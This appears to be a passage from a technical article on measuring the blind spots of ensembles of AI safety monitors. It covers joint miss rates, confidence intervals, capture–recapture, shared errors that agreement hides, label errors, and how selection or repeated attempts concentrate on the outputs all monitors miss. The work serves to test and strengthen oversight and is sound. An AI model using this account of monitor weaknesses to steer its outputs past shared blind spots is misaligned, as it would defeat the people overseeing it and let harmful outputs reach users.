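The Decider was an exception on one set of essays by language learners. Sending its uncertain cases to Google's model produced a system 17.4 points more accurate than Google's model alone, because the Decider was often right where that model was wrong. But the Decider was so much stronger on these essays that it was more accurate alone than in the combination. Complementary errors help only if the combination has a reliable way to pick the judge that is more likely to be right.

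These tests covered the quality of writing and answers, so the overlap in errors may differ when models judge harm. They still weaken the assumption that a model with a different architecture makes different errors.

### Choosing the next monitor

Whether two monitors differ in developer, design or input is only a clue to whether they miss different outputs. For an any-flag ensemble, the quantity that matters can be measured directly. Let m be the share of harmful outputs that the current ensemble misses, and c the share of those misses that a candidate monitor would catch. After adding the candidate, the ensemble misses

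m(1 − c)

This formula does not include the candidate's overall detection rate. A good monitor may mostly detect harm that the ensemble already catches.

Keeping total false alarms fixed usually requires stricter thresholds on the existing monitors. If these raise the ensemble's own miss rate from m to m + l, the miss rate with the candidate is (m + l)(1 − c), where c now refers to the larger set of misses. The addition helps only if

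c > l/(m + l)

Suppose the ensemble misses 5% of harmful outputs. Candidate X detects 90% of harmful outputs overall but only 10% of those the ensemble misses. Candidate Y detects 60% overall and 40% of those the ensemble misses.

| | Ensemble's misses with X | Ensemble's misses with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Existing thresholds can stay as they are | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Stricter thresholds first raise misses to 6.5% | 5.9% | 3.9% |

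Y is the better choice in both cases. In the second, adding X makes the ensemble worse, because X catches less than the 23% of misses needed to offset the stricter thresholds. This assumes that each candidate catches the same share of the larger set of misses as it did of the original set. In practice, the operator should set every threshold for the new total false-alarm rate before counting the misses.

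A candidate monitor should also add more catches than the monitors already in use would if they were allowed the same number of extra false alarms. In Karne's test, gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard together caught only about 8 more requests than gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have with as many false alarms.

Choosing one monitor at a time may not lead to the best set. Suppose the ensemble misses 100 outputs, and three candidate monitors each raise the same number of false alarms. The first catches 40 of the missed outputs. The second and third catch 35 each, with no overlap between them, but each overlaps with the first on 20. An operator who starts with the first candidate reaches 55 after adding either of the others, while the second and third together catch 70. Testing candidates in pairs is therefore worthwhile when there is room for two new monitors.

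An operator can also train a candidate monitor on outputs that the ensemble misses, much as AdaBoost concentrates on its earlier members' errors. The operator then has to measure its value on misses outside its training data, since it may have memorised the ones it was trained on.

The formula needs adjusting for other ways of combining monitors. When the ensemble averages scores, a candidate monitor's own flags are not enough to determine what it adds, so the operator should compare the whole ensemble's miss rate with and without the candidate at the same false-alarm rate. In two-stage screening, the best second monitor clears many of the first monitor's false alarms while confirming nearly all of its correct flags.

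## How to estimate joint misses

To judge what another monitor would add, an operator needs to know how many harmful outputs the current ensemble misses. The operator can measure this most directly by running all the monitors on the same known harmful outputs and counting those that none of them flags.

### Counting joint misses instead of calculating them

An operator could also calculate the joint miss rate of two monitors from their miss rates and ρ. If all three figures come from the same outputs, this adds no information, because the formula returns the number of joint misses divided by the number of outputs. It can also make the result look more certain than it is, because a small error in ρ can change the joint miss rate substantially. With 1,000 harmful outputs, an estimate of ρ near zero has a standard error of about 0.03. For two monitors that each miss 5%, increasing ρ from zero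 by one standard error raises the joint miss rate from 0.25% to 0.40%. The uncertainty is easier to see in a count, since 0.25% of 1,000 outputs is only two or three joint misses.

Using a ρ measured on a different pair of monitors is riskier. In Yang's tests, two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and their misses had a correlation of 0.43. A monitor made of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4%. With ρ = 0.43, the formula predicts that the rules and one of the judges would both miss 5.9% of the actions. They both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

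With three or more monitors, correlations between pairs are not enough, so there is no substitute for counting.

### How many harmful outputs a test needs

The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives a range for the joint miss rate based on a count of joint misses. Suppose k of n harmful outputs get past every monitor. The upper end of the 95% interval is the joint miss rate at which k or fewer joint misses would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time.

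| Joint misses in 1,000 harmful outputs | 95% interval for the joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0.37% |
| 2 | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| 5 | 0.16% to 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.48% to 1.8% |
| 37 | 2.6% to 5.1% |

Yang's two judges both missed 29 of the 560 actions, which gives an interval of 3.5% to 7.4% for the joint miss rate, well above the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules and the judge both missed seven, which gives an interval of 0.5% to 2.6%. That interval is consistent with independence, but also with a joint miss rate almost twice what independence predicts. Yang therefore concludes only that the test detected no correlation for this pair, and uses counts of five or fewer only to set limits on the joint miss rate.

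When a test finds no joint misses at all, there is a simple shortcut called the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a clean test supports a rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmful examples. (The table's limit for zero misses is higher, about 3.7/n, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% on each side.)

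The 3,000 examples are enough only if none of them is a joint miss. With one joint miss, the operator needs about 4,700 examples to support the same claim, and with two, about 6,300. Even if the true rate is 0.05%, half the target, a test with 3,000 examples has a 78% chance of containing at least one joint miss.

Near-copies also provide less evidence than the same number of independent examples. Suppose the 3,000 outputs come from 300 requests, each in ten wordings, and joint misses have a correlation of 0.5 between wordings of the same request. By Kish's formula, the outputs are equivalent to about 545 independent examples, so finding no joint misses supports only a joint miss rate below about 0.55%.

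*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that hospitals run a similar test by counting the cases that a doctor and a medical language model both get wrong. The hospital would set the highest acceptable rate of shared errors in advance. In the paper's example of 1,000 cases, the doctor errs on 9.5%, the model on 7.5% and both on 1.5%, about twice the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent. The exact confidence interval for the shared error rate is 0.8% to 2.5%. If the hospital's limit were 2%, 1,000 cases would be too few to show whether the rate was acceptable, and the hospital would have to check more cases or restrict the model's use.

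### Harmful outputs that no monitor flagged

An operator can easily collect harmful examples by reviewing flagged traffic, but this sample leaves out the outputs that every monitor missed, which are the ones needed to estimate joint misses.

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A misses | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

A reviewer who reads only flagged outputs finds 85 harmful ones. In this sample, A's miss rate appears to be 5.9% instead of 20%, B's 11.8% instead of 25%, and the joint miss rate zero instead of 15%. The error correlation is 0.58 across all harmful outputs but −0.09 in the reviewer's sample, so two monitors whose misses overlap heavily look slightly complementary.

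Medical researchers face this problem in trials of screening tests, where usually only people who test positive have a definitive examination. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) explains that such trials cannot estimate what share of all cases a test detects, but can still estimate how two tests compare. In the example, the reviewer can work out that A catches 80/75 times as many harmful outputs as B, because the unknown total cancels.

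Some missed cases are discovered later. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* describes trials that count a patient as healthy when both tests miss the disease, unless a doctor diagnoses it during the follow-up period. Reports from users and victims can serve as follow-up for monitors, but only for harm that someone notices and traces back to the model.

### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate how many animals they never saw by catching and marking some, releasing them, and later catching a second group. If 10% of the second group carry marks, the first catch probably included about 10% of the population. Software engineers have used the same method since the 1990s to estimate how many defects their inspectors overlooked.

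Applied to the two monitors, the method starts from B's 75 catches. A caught 70 of them, or 93%. If A catches the same share of all harmful outputs, its 80 catches imply a total of

80 × 75/70 ≈ 86

The reviewer has already seen 85, so the estimate implies about one unseen harmful output. There are 15.

The error comes from assuming that A's chance of catching an output does not depend on whether B catches it. Outputs that B catches tend to be easy to catch, so A catches a larger share of them than it does overall. When two monitors' misses are positively correlated, the estimate of joint misses is too low on average.

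Yang's counts show that the accuracy of capture–recapture depends heavily on which monitors are paired. Using only the harmful actions that at least one of the two judges caught, it would have estimated that both judges missed about two more, when they had both missed 29. For the rules and one of the same judges, it would have estimated eight joint misses, when there were seven. An operator who has only the flagged actions can't tell which estimate to trust.

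Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on a related problem, estimating how many AI agents' actions were missing from all of a system's incomplete logs. A separate ledger supplied the true count. With only two logs of the same kind, which lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs, and the average estimate was 54 actions too low, out of more than 300. When Theodoro added a different kind of evidence, a record of the state in which the agents had left their environment, the interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs were excluded for technical faults, and counting them all as failures gives 269 of 300.

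In simulations, Theodoro also found that the method can fail without visible sign. When the logs lost an additional fifth of the actions that the final state did not show, the interval contained the true count only 19% of the time but was barely wider than before.

Even with a more elaborate model, every such estimate needs an assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones, and this assumption cannot be tested with the data. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, point out that models can fit the same data equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals. They recommend producing no estimate when nobody can justify the assumption.

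For monitors of the same kind, a low capture–recapture estimate is therefore not reassuring. A high one is worth investigating, although labelling mistakes can also cause it. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how errors in genetic identification create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again, which inflates the estimated population. A harmless output that one monitor flags and a reviewer wrongly confirms as harmful inflates the estimate in the same way.

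### Agreement does not expose a shared error

Some systems treat agreement between models as evidence that the models are right, and send a case to a person only when the models disagree. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) proves that agreement contains no information about an error that all the models share.

For monitors, let Y be 1 if an output is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Let c be 1 if all the monitors share an error on it, and let e be 1 if one particular monitor makes an additional error of its own. Each error reverses the verdict, so monitor A's verdict is

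Z_A = Y ⊕ c ⊕ e_A

where ⊕ is addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. Monitor B's verdict has the same form. Combining the two gives

Z_A ⊕ Z_B = e_A ⊕ e_B

The left side is 1 when the monitors disagree. Y and c cancel, so the rate of disagreement is the same whether the shared error affects no outputs or thousands.

Gun showed this with four language models that read 15,600 annual reports from American companies. The models looked for debt covenants with a numerical limit, such as a promise to keep debt below four times earnings. At first, Gun counted only limits in the main body of a report. When Gun also counted limits in attached loan contracts, the share of reports that each model flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. On 310 reports, all four models gave the same answer before the change and the opposite answer after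 it.

To find the remaining shared errors, Gun had two other language models read a sample of complete reports and personally settled their disagreements. An estimated 5.2% of the reports in which all four original models had found no limit contained one (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%). These missed reports made up about one in eight of all reports with a limit. Under a narrower definition of a covenant, the 5.2% falls to about 1%. The two additional models could also share errors with the original four, so the true rates remain uncertain.

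All 16 shared misses in the main sample came from rules that the four models had in common. In five cases, the software that selected passages for the models had left out the relevant one. In eight, the instructions did not cover the kind of clause the models missed.

Statistical models that infer accuracy from agreement did not help. Gun fitted a standard one, which estimated a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that a report contained a limit when all four models output "no". Gorbett and colleagues' contradiction check can detect some shared errors without labels, but not when the monitors are consistently wrong.

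Someone therefore has to examine outputs that every monitor passed. When harm is rare, a random sample of these is nearly useless. In the earlier example, 100 of a million outputs were harmful. If every monitor misses the same 20, a random sample of 3,000 passed outputs has only about a 6% chance of including even one of them. If the sample contains no harmful outputs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of harm among passed outputs. That bound still allows about 1,000 missed harmful outputs, ten times the total number of harmful outputs in the example.

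An operator can find more joint misses by sampling more heavily where they seem likely, and can then give those outputs less weight in the estimate. Gun sampled separately from reports with and without an attached loan contract, and found an overlooked limit in 11 of the 60 reports with a contract and 5 of the 120 without. The monitors' scores are a poor guide for choosing where to sample, because every monitor may give a low score to an output in a shared blind spot. The output's topic or a user's complaint may be more informative.

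The alternative is to test the monitors on harmful outputs that people wrote or collected without using the monitors. This makes joint misses easy to count, but the result applies to real traffic only if the test outputs resemble it.

### Wrong labels that look like joint misses

Labeling mistakes can make joint misses seem more common than they are. If a harmless output in the test set is mislabeled "harmful", good monitors will all pass it, and this will count as a joint miss.

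A few harmless outputs mislabelled as harmful can account for most of the measured joint misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of harmful outputs, their errors are independent, and they pass nearly all harmless outputs. Their true joint miss rate is 0.25%. If 1% of the outputs labelled harmful are really harmless, the measured rate is about 1.25%, five times too high, and the error correlation appears to be 0.16 instead of zero. Adding more good monitors increases the relative error, because together they catch more of the harmful outputs but still pass the mislabelled ones.

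In an early example, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models' answers to a multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions. All 37 were wrong on 160 questions. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. In six of these seven cases, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But Bradley thought these were exceptions and that the labelled answer was right for most questions.

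Gun found something similar with twelve newer models, which judged whether passages from 500 documents described a debt covenant. Gun checked 11 documents on which all twelve models had contradicted the reference label. The label was wrong in seven, the models were wrong in two, and two were unclear. Correcting the seven labels hardly changed how often models contradicted the labels together. In the typical pair, both models did so about 5.5 times as often as independence would predict before the correction and 5.6 times as often after it. When all the models disagree with a label, there is good reason to check it, but wrong labels do not explain correlated errors in general.

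Joint misses by monitors all look the same, unlike answers to a multiple-choice question, so a person has to reread each one. This usually takes little time because there are few of them, but rereading them will not uncover harmful outputs that the labeller marked as harmless.

### When the outputs change

A well-measured joint miss rate describes only the kind of outputs in the test. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared guard models on prompts from public collections and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and the other models' accuracy fell by 6.5 to 45.6 percentage points. With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, far less than Qwen3Guard's fall. The models may have trained on some of the public prompts, or the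 new ones may have been harder.

If every monitor in an ensemble showed the same fall, the ensemble's strength would drop from 0.82 to −0.32, and Breiman's theorem would no longer give a bound.

Newer guards do better on at least some unfamiliar material. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a model that decides whether an AI agent should carry out an action, ask the user first or refuse. The model was right 85.4% of the time on a service not covered in its training, compared with 76.3% for GPT-5.5. Mo, Wen and colleagues (*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, 2026) built a system that sends each input to a guard specialised in that kind of threat, and it generalised better than strong existing guards. These tests differ too much from Young's to compare the results directly, and Mo and colleagues still think it is unclear whether current guards work beyond narrow tests.

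Joint misses can also rise when the outputs change, even if nobody is trying to get past the monitors. Yang's rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in two collections that helped shape them, and 52.9% in a third collection from areas the rules did not cover. In the collection used to tune the rules, none of the 129 harmful actions got past both the rules and a judge, whichever judge was used. In the third collection, between one and seven of the 87 harmful actions got past both, depending on the judge, if a referral to a human reviewer counts as a miss.

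Selection has a larger effect. In the opening example of two monitors, A missed 100 harmful outputs and B missed 37 of those. Suppose a company trains a model to produce only outputs that A passes, and the remaining harmful outputs are like those 100. A now misses all of them, and B's miss rate rises from 10% to 37%, although the training didn't use B. The earlier ρ of 0.3 doesn't apply to these outputs, and a new ρ is undefined because A's errors no longer vary.

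If the company uses both monitors for the selection, the only harmful outputs left are the 37 joint misses. That is much less harmful output than before, but the monitors catch none of it.

A person who keeps trying until something gets through also selects for joint misses. If the joint miss rate is 0.1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds. Yang warns that measured independence between two monitors offers no protection against an attack aimed at the outputs they both miss.

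An operator therefore has to repeat the count whenever the traffic, the model or the monitors change, using harmful outputs that weren't used to train or tune the monitors. Small new test sets can reveal a large drop in performance, as Young's did, but they can't establish a low joint miss rate. Even if an ensemble caught all 145 harmful outputs in a new test set, the result would only support a joint miss rate below about 2%.
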